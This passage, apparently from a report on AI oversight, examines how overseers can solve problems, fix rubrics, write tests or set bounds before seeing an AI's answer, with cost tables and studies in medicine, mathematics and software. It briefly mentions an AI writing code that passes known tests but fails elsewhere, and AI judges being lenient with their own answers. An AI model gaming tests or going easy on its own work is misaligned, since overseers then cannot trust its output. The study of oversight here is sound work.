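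*Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results with other models. Checking each of 32 solutions once with written reasoning took over 50% more computing than producing them. A small model that scored each solution without writing anything added only 2% to the computing. Combining its scores with the vote improved accuracy by up to 5.1% over voting alone.

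These experiments were about choosing the best of many answers from one model, whereas an overseer has to accept or reject a particular answer. The amount of compute they used is still relevant to solve-first oversight. If a written check is as long as a solution, an AI judge can solve the problem itself with the same amount of compute, and a program can compare two short answers with almost none. The main objection to the work involved in solving first therefore applies much more to people than to AI judges.

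For proofs and other long answers, which a program can't simply compare, one longer check may be a better use of computing than several quick ones. Pandit and colleagues found that giving the model gpt-oss-120B more room to reason raised its score for judging steps from 61 to 75 out of 100. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick checks by a smaller version of the model hardly helped.

### The cost of catching one more error

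This example uses assumed numbers to combine the time spent on solving and on disputes. An AI is wrong in 10% of cases. An overseer who solves each problem first takes 30 minutes per case and catches 80% of the errors, while one who reviews the AI's answer takes 10 minutes and catches 60%. Both also dispute some correct answers, so the solver disputes 26% of all cases and the reviewer 15%. Each dispute takes another 20 minutes, and we assume for now that it ends with the right answer.

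| Per 100 cases | Solve first | Review first |
|---|---|---|
| Solving or reviewing | 3,000 minutes | 1,000 minutes |
| Settling disputes | 520 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Total per case | 35.2 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Errors caught, out of 10 | 8 | 6 |

Solving first takes 2,220 more minutes (37 hours) per 100 cases and catches two more errors, or 18.5 hours for each extra error caught. That saves time overall if a missed error would take a colleague a month to fix, but not if it would take an hour.

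*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses the same kind of figure to compare work done with and without AI, and calls it the break-even defect cost. Organisations with different stakes can use the same calculation, because each can compare the figure with what an error would cost it. But an average can hide rare disasters. Patwardhan and colleagues report that when experts rated the cases in which GPT-5's work had lost to a human professional's, they judged the AI's work catastrophic in about 3% of their ratings.

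The AI's error rate matters as much as the stakes. In the example, the solver disputes 20% of the AI's correct answers and the reviewer disputes 10%. If those rates and the share of errors each person catches stay the same at any AI error rate *e*, solving first adds 110/*e* + 10 minutes for each extra error it catches. The table compares this with the time reviewing adds for each error it catches when the alternative is no check.

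| AI's error rate | Reviewing is worthwhile if a missed error costs more than | Solving first is worthwhile if a missed error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83 minutes | 377 minutes |
| 10% | 217 minutes | 1,110 minutes |
| 1% | 2,017 minutes | 11,010 minutes |

As an AI becomes more accurate, an overseer facing the same stakes can go from solving problems first to only reviewing the AI's answers, and then to accepting them unchecked. If a missed error wastes 500 minutes, the overseer should solve first when the AI is wrong 30% of the time, only review when it is wrong 10% of the time, and accept its answers when it is wrong 1% of the time. This assumes that errors don't become more serious as they become rarer.

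The calculation also depends heavily on how long solving takes. If it took 12 minutes instead of 30, catching each extra error would take only 210 minutes. If the overseer had to do the whole task anyway and hiding the AI's answer added 92 seconds, as in the trial of physicians after the exclusions, it would take about 77 minutes. That assumes the overseer would still catch two extra errors per 100 cases, which the trial didn't show.

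The assumption most favourable to solving first is that every dispute ends correctly, because the solver wrongly disputes 18 correct answers per 100 cases and the reviewer only 9. If overseers settle 90% of disputes correctly, solving first catches 1.8 more errors per 100 cases but also rejects 0.9 more correct answers. If they settle fewer than about 82% correctly, the false rejections it adds outnumber the false acceptances it prevents. The people in Berger and colleagues' datasets settled only about 52% correctly. An organisation whose overseers do no better should improve adjudication before paying for more solving.

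### Solving a random sample

An organisation can't use these figures unless it knows how often its AI is wrong, and underestimating this can waste a lot of time. Lijo models a worker who chooses how long to check an AI's draft. In one example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it loses 600. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time but the worker believes it is wrong 1% of the time, the worker spends about 12 fewer minutes checking and repairing each draft, but missed errors turn that saving into an overall loss of 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the error rate tenfold loses only 7 minutes.

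Lijo also tested the effect of this mistake on an AI reviewer that checked briefs with nine financial figures each. When the prompt gave a tenth of the true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief than when it gave the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none.

Overseers can estimate the error rate by solving a random sample of cases first, but this doesn't reduce the time needed to catch each extra error. In the earlier example, solving 10% of cases first and reviewing the rest would take 15.2 minutes per case and catch 6.2 errors per 100, still at 1,110 minutes for each extra error. The benefit is that overseers learn about the other 90% of cases, including what kinds of mistakes reviewers miss.

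Small samples can't show that an AI is safe to leave unchecked. If *n* randomly chosen answers contain no errors, we can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile when fewer than 0.85% of drafts contain an error, and showing that the rate is that low takes 352 drafts in a row without one. Solving that many at 30 minutes each would take 176 hours. An overseer who misses a fifth of errors would need about 440 drafts, and errors that the overseer and the AI share would never show up in the sample.

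### Solving only the risky cases

Choosing cases by risk can reduce the extra time needed to catch each additional error. Suppose 20 of the 100 cases in the example contain five of the ten errors, and the overseer can tell in advance which 20. Solving only those first would take an extra 450 minutes and catch one more error. That is half the benefit of solving every case first, for about a fifth of the extra time. An organisation could also select the cases in which an error would do the most harm, even if the AI is no more likely to be wrong about them.

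The Swedish MASAI trial of 105,915 women tested using an AI system's risk score to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with the top score of 10. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader. Reading 90% once and 10% twice takes 45% fewer readings than reading all of them twice, which is close to the 44.2% reduction in workload that *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports.

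Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with this arrangement and 5.0 with standard double reading. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that cancers appearing between screenings, which include those that screening missed, were 12% less common, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is good evidence that a programme can concentrate its second readings on some scans without finding fewer cancers. It is not evidence for solving first, because the radiologists had the AI's output to help them read the scans, which may explain the extra cancers found.

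Selecting cases by risk works only as well as the risk score. In a Norwegian study of the same AI system, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening found, but to only 45.0% of those that appeared between screenings. If overseers solve a problem themselves first only when the AI reports low confidence in its answer, they will usually skip the problems it gets confidently wrong.

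When correct answers are rare, as with attempts at open research problems, an AI filter can reject the worst ones before an expert spends time on any. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, calculate how many solutions an expert must review for each correct one that gets through. If *p* is the share of solutions that are correct, and the filter rejects a share *t* of wrong solutions and *f* of correct ones, the number is

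1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*) / (*p*(1 − *f*)).

Suppose 5% of solutions are correct, and the filter rejects 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. The expert then reviews nine solutions for each correct one, compared with 20 without the filter.

Their filter first proposes possible errors, then decides whether each is real and serious. Separating these steps helps because confirming a proposed error is easier than finding one. On a set of research problems, the same model scored 0.90 when it judged specific proposed errors and 0.68 when it judged whole solutions, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Compared with taking a vote among ordinary AI checks, the filter reduced the number of wrong solutions that experts would have to review by 46% on average, and by 57% after further training. Experts could then have time to solve the remaining problems before seeing the AI's answers, although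 knowing that a solution has passed a filter may make them more likely to approve it.

Overseers would see what a filter or risk score misses if they also solved a random sample of the cases marked low-risk before looking at the AI's answers. In the example with 20 risky cases, solving four of the other 80 first would add about 90 minutes per 100 cases. An organisation would learn very little from four cases, but after a year of such samples it would have a much better idea of whether it is solving the right cases first.

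## Tasks the overseer cannot solve alone

An overseer may be unable to solve a problem first because it is too hard, would take too long, has many acceptable answers, or arises only from the AI's own work. In each case the overseer can still commit to something before looking at the AI's answer, such as a list of requirements or the solution to one small part.

### Four obstacles

Nobody has solved an open research problem, so no overseer can be expected to solve one before looking at an AI's answer. In 2026, an AI system for research mathematics proved three open conjectures in relative Langlands duality, part of a research programme that connects number theory with geometry. The system found errors in its attempts with the filter that Nie and colleagues built, and experts have confirmed the proofs. Those experts could check proofs they had not found themselves, but many overseers could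 neither find nor check them.

To imitate an overseer who can't solve the problem, Nie and colleagues used weak models as checkers. They built a filter on one of these models and limited it to rejecting at most 5% of correct solutions. On research-level problems, the filter caught 58% of the wrong solutions, or 62% after further training, compared with 36% for a vote among ordinary AI checks. The filter saves experts a lot of reading, but more than a third of the wrong solutions still reach them.

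Other problems are within the overseer's ability but would take too long to solve. When Nie and colleagues ran their filter on 11 of OpenAI's mathematical preprints, it found mistakes in all 11, and OpenAI's own models had overlooked these mistakes. A mistake may not overturn a paper's main result, but somebody has to check. A specialist could do this for one paper, but AI systems can write papers faster than specialists can read them, let alone work out the results independently. An overseer who lacks only time can still solve a random sample of cases before looking at the AI's answers.

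Many everyday tasks have no single right answer. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes HealthBench Professional, an OpenAI test with 525 cases in which an AI has to write the next message in a conversation with a clinician. Two good physicians would rarely write the same message, so a difference between the overseer's message and the AI's is not evidence of a mistake.

Finally, some questions arise only from the AI's own work. If an AI reports that a program crashes when a file name is blank, the overseer probably never thought to ask about blank file names. The overseer could search the whole program for flaws before opening the report, but that is a far bigger task than checking one flaw. Likewise, nobody had asked about the mistaken steps in OpenAI's preprints until the filter flagged them. Agents' actions raise such questions too. PhysicianBench, which *InclusionMed* also describes, gives AI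 agents 100 tasks in a simulated system of patient records, where they look up information, take action and document what they did. A supervisor can't judge an action in advance if they never expected the agent to take it.

An overseer who expects such reports can decide beforehand what would make one serious. The filter classes each proposed error as not real, minor or substantial. Nie and colleagues point out that the boundary between minor and substantial depends on the task, because an error that is harmless in a proof sketch could cause an accident in working software. A maintainer who has already decided that any crash on user input is urgent is less able to dismiss a report of one because it arrives at an inconvenient time.

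An overseer who can solve fewer than about half of the problems may gain little from trying them first, as Lin and colleagues found for AI judges on exam questions. One alternative is to judge a debate between two AI systems.

### Answering what one knows

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. This is encouraging for overseers who know less than the AI. Participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific information, which suggested that ordinary conversation could be a useful form of oversight.

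Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found a simpler explanation for part of the gain. In the 399 conversations about questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. Each extra message went with 7% lower odds of being right, and people did best when they sent no messages at all. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model.

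One would expect this if people answered the question themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model otherwise. People who follow this rule can score higher than either they or the model would alone, even if no one catches the model in a mistake by questioning it. On a test of 100 four-choice questions, someone who knows 40 answers and guesses the rest will get about 55 right. A model that is right 65% of the time, both on the questions the person knows and on the others, will get 65. If the person answers the 40 they know and uses the model's answers for the other 60, they will get 40 plus 39, or 79.

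The table gives results for different models and questions. The strong model in the second row is right on 39 of the 40 questions the person can answer and 54 of the others.

| | Person alone | Model alone | Person following the rule | Model's mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, person knows 40 answers | 55 | 65 | 79 | 14 of 35 |
| Strong model, person knows 40 answers | 55 | 93 | 94 | 1 of 7 |
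| Strong model, harder questions, person knows none | 25 | 80 | 80 | 0 of 20 |

A stronger model will usually know most of what its overseer knows, so its remaining mistakes will be on questions where the overseer defers to it. On questions entirely beyond the overseer, following the rule means accepting every answer. An experiment with a weak model can therefore show a large gain from a method that would catch none of a strong model's mistakes.

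The message counts don't prove that people followed this rule. People probably ask more about difficult questions, and they would get more of those wrong even if the conversation helped. The explanation also fits the other half of the data poorly. Those questions came from QuALITY, a test about long stories, and participants had only five minutes, too little to read a story in full. Hardly anyone could have known the answers already, so whatever people gained on these questions must have come from something other than prior knowledge. Recchia and colleagues also found no relationship on these questions between a conversation's length and its success.

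### Physicians with and without a model's answer

For HealthBench, a 2025 test that 262 doctors in 60 countries helped create, OpenAI compared physicians who wrote medical answers on their own with physicians who started from a model's answer. The test contains 5,000 realistic conversations, and a model grades each reply against criteria that doctors wrote. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians who wrote without help scored lowest. Physicians who edited answers from September 2024 models improved on them. By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's newer models, GPT-4.1 and o3, outscored the physicians.

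When the models were weaker, reading the AI's answer first produced better replies than working alone. But the comparison had no group that wrote an answer, read the model's and then combined the two, so we can't tell from it whether the physicians should have written first. It also measured the quality of the final reply, not how many of the model's errors the physicians noticed. OpenAI acknowledges that doctors don't normally write chat messages to patients, and GPT-4.1 graded the replies while also being one of the models tested.

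*Editing with AI* (2025) gives some idea of how doctors edit a model's drafts. They corrected factual errors, replaced vague or overcautious statements and added details the model had left out. They spent much of their effort scanning long drafts for problems, and one doctor complained of "a maze of information". To notice that something is missing, a doctor needs some idea of what the reply should contain, and a long, fluent draft may make that harder to keep in mind.

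In a later comparison on HealthBench Professional, doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. OpenAI built the test, and about a third of the cases came from doctors' deliberate attempts to expose the models' weaknesses. The published comparison has no group of doctors who used a model's answer, so it doesn't show whether editing still helps.

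Doctors wrote the criteria for this test too, and the AI's replies met them better than the doctors' own replies did. People can apparently specify what a good answer needs even when their own answer would lack it.

### Criteria fixed in advance

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading answers, usually with points for each. An overseer who writes one before reading the AI's answer can't adjust the standard to fit that answer. If the rubric for a medical reply requires a warning about a drug interaction, a reply without the warning will lose those points even if it is friendly and well organised.

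Much of the evidence that setting criteria in advance works comes from research on hiring. In experiments by Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), which *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes, students chose between a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One applicant was streetwise and the other was well educated. Students tended to favour the man whether he was the streetwise applicant or the educated one. The discrimination shrank when they had to decide which quality mattered more before they saw the applicants. *Why so Few, Still?* explains that without this step, people treated education as important if the male applicant had it and discounted it if he did not.

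The original bias may not be reliable. When researchers repeated the basic experiment about 15 years later with a larger sample, men favoured the female applicant instead. But fixed criteria have also worked elsewhere. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* reports a contest between 30 ways of reducing bias towards attractive applicants in a mock admissions task. The most successful had people commit to criteria beforehand, whether they wrote the criteria themselves or received them from the researchers. On the same task, warning people about possible biases made no difference, and neither did rewarding accuracy with a donation to charity. This suggests that rules that only ask overseers to stay aware of their tendency to trust machines may not help much.

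A 2019 experiment by Ebersole comes closer to an overseer's work because people had to judge evidence. They read studies comparing day care with home care. Normally, people criticized a study's methods if its result contradicted what they already believed. This effect disappeared among people who had said in advance which of two research methods they considered more valid.

None of these experiments involved an AI's answer, and the participants knew enough to apply their own criteria. A criterion such as "gives the correct dose" helps only an overseer who knows the dose or can look it up. It is also hard to think of every criterion beforehand. *Why so Few, Still?* notes that hiring committees struggle to write down exactly what they are looking for.

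In *CLR-voyance* (2026), clinicians graded an AI's advice on hospital patients using rubrics that another AI had drafted, and they could add their own criteria. The advice already met 25 of the 30 criteria they added. The researchers take this as a sign that the rubrics had gaps. But the clinicians could see the advice, so they may also have added criteria that rewarded whatever it happened to include, much as the students did with the male applicant's education. An organisation could let overseers add criteria after reading an answer but record those criteria separately, to see how many verdicts depend on them.

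Some criteria for an agent's work can specify the result without specifying how to reach it. PhysicianBench has 670 checkpoints for its 100 tasks. A program checks some of them by inspecting the patient's record after the agent finishes, and graders use rubrics to assess the agent's reasoning and notes. The agent passes a task only if it passes every checkpoint. This catches a missing prescription regardless of how the agent did the task, but it won't catch a harmful action that no checkpoint covers.

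### Tests written before the code

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected result. Someone who can't write the program can often say what it should do in a few cases. For a program that raises a price by 20% and then lowers it by 20%, an overseer could write down that 100 should become 96, and the test would fail if the program returned 100.

Someone who reads a program before writing tests for it may copy its mistakes into the tests. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens when a language model writes the tests. They inserted faults into 145 past changes to three open-source projects, choosing faults that the projects' own tests did not detect. The model then wrote tests for the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of its tests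 required the faulty behaviour, and only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed the fault.

The way such tools work makes this worse. The model could revise each test up to six times until it passed on the code in front of it. Existing tools discard tests that never pass, so they would discard the tests that reveal a fault. Charoosaei and colleagues kept these tests only to count them. After later changes to the project, 83% to 91% of the tests that required faulty behaviour still required it. When a developer fixes the fault, such a test fails and makes the correct code look broken.

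Language models make the same mistake when they check tests they did not write. In *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), a model was less likely to recognise a correct test when shown faulty code. In one case it rejected the expected value because the method was "expected to return -2", a value it had inferred from the code.

In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), 11 models wrote tests after seeing either correct or faulty code. On 41 examples from real projects, the tests caught 13.5% of bugs when the models had seen correct code and 7.1% when they had seen faulty code. Describing what the code was supposed to do improved bug detection by about a third. Faulty code misled models less if they had written it themselves, which is surprising because AI judges tend to be too lenient with their own answers.

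That comparison shows the harm that faulty code does, but an overseer who writes tests first sees no code. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) tested this situation with ten real bugs. Five models wrote the expected results from a plain-language requirement, without access to the code, and their results followed the requirement more closely than they followed the program. However, the researchers had written each requirement by comparing the faulty program with its repaired version, so it described precisely the behaviour that the repair changed, which an ordinary requirement might not mention. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also kept the faulty program out of the prompt, to get reliable expected results from a model.

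People seem to benefit as well. TiCoder is a system that generates several versions of a program, finds inputs on which they disagree and asks the user what the program should do. The user's reply eliminates some of the versions. *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives the example of a request for the elements that two lists share. If the lists are 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3, the answer could be either 2 or 2, 2. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) reports a study of 15 professional developers, in which those using TiCoder judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often as those without it, and with less mental effort.

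TiCoder's users commit to what the program should do before they judge the code, but they don't work out the expected outputs themselves. TiCoder shows them an input and a proposed output, and they answer yes, no or undefined. The proposed output may sway them, just as a proposed answer may sway an overseer. A stricter version would show only the input and ask the user to write the output.

Giving tests to the AI before it starts also improves its code, according to research cited in *Leveraging Test Driven Development with Large Language Models* (2025). But an AI that has seen the tests can write a program that passes them and fails on other inputs. An overseer can share some of the tests to improve the code and hold back the rest to check for such failures. Even hidden tests only catch faults that affect the chosen inputs, and an overseer who has misunderstood the task will write the wrong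 expected results.

### Bounds, special cases and lists of likely mistakes

An overseer who can't calculate an answer may still be able to estimate its size. Given five seconds, students in Tversky and Kahneman's study badly underestimated the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. Someone with a little more time could notice that 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 is 1,680 and that the remaining numbers multiply to 24, so the product must lie between 1,680 × 20 and 1,680 × 25, or 33,600 and 42,000. An overseer who knew this could reject an answer of 2,250, but would not catch an AI that swapped two digits of the correct answer, 40,320, and wrote 40,230.

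A bound like this is safer than a guess because any answer outside a correct bound is wrong. A guess can be wrong and can act as an anchor, so a difference between it and the AI's answer is hard to interpret. No experiment seems to have tested whether writing down a bound or rough estimate first helps people catch an AI's mistakes.

Overseers can also solve a special case of the problem. For example, a price that rises by 100% and then falls by 100% ends at zero, which refutes, without any algebra, the claim that a rise and a fall of the same percentage always cancel. A special case can't prove a general claim. It is best to choose one that the AI is unlikely to have used as an example, because a claim that such changes always lower the price by 4% would pass a check at 20% but fail one at 100%.

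When a long answer consists of separate parts, the overseer can solve a few of them before reading the AI's versions. If a financial report contains 20 calculations and one is wrong, an overseer who correctly solves five at random has a 25% chance of finding the mistake. That is low for a single report, but the overseer can pick the calculations that matter most, and the AI shouldn't know in advance which ones they will choose.

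Most of the evidence for solving special cases comes from programming, where a test with an expected result is a special case. *Leveraging Test Driven Development with Large Language Models* also describes research in which students work through an example before writing code, which may help them track how well they understand the problem. Those students were learning to solve problems themselves, so we can't infer from the research how many of someone else's mistakes an overseer would catch this way.

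Finally, an overseer can list the places where an answer is likely to go wrong. Before reading a solution to *x*² = 5*x*, someone who remembers school algebra might write "dividing by something that could be zero". If the AI divided both sides by *x* and missed the solution 0, that note would direct them to the faulty step. For an agent that books travel, the list might include opening files that it doesn't need. Unlike a rubric, such a list only helps the overseer decide where to look and doesn't set a standard for accepting the answer.

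There is no direct evidence that writing the list in advance helps. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, lists of questions for checking GPT-4's answers did not help participants, but GPT-4 had written those lists itself with its answer already in view. The filter by Nie and colleagues does help, and it too proposes errors only after reading the solution. It looks for errors in the whole solution and also repeatedly splits it into smaller parts, checking each one. An overseer could do the same after working through their own list, since a list written beforehand cannot include a mistake specific to one answer.

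### Machine-checked proof

For some problems, an overseer can accept an AI's answer without being able to find the proof or even follow it. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the AI writes a statement and its proof in a formal language. A small program then checks that every step follows from the assumptions and earlier steps by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing the explanation is, so reading the proof before trying the problem does no harm. The system can also list every unproved assumption the proof relies on.

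The overseer still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended question. Suppose someone asks for every number whose square is five times itself, and an AI tries to prove that the only one is 5. The proof checker will reject the proof because it divides by the number, which could be zero. If the statement instead covers only *positive* numbers, it is true and the checker will accept the proof, but the person who asked won't learn that 0 is also an answer.

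Formal definitions can also differ from everyday ones. In Lean's natural numbers, which start at zero, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. A developer who used these numbers to represent a shop's stock could easily prove that stock never falls below zero, even if the shop had sold goods it didn't have. A statement's assumptions can also contradict each other, in which case anything follows from them.

This problem is more common in software than in mathematics, because few programs come with an exact statement of what they should do. *Intent Formalization* describes it as a grand challenge to turn what people want into something a machine can check. TiCoder's method of asking about specific cases suggests one way to examine a formal statement. For example, an overseer who tries *x* = 0 will see that it satisfies the original equation but that the statement about positive numbers excludes it.

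Overseers can also apply solve-first to the statement alone, writing their own formal version of the question before seeing the AI's. They then ask the AI to prove that the two are equivalent, and the checker can confirm that proof as well. If the AI can't supply one, the statements may differ, and the overseer can look for a case where they do. Writing a statement is often far easier than proving it, so overseers can do this for many problems they could never solve, but it won't reveal a requirement that both versions leave out.
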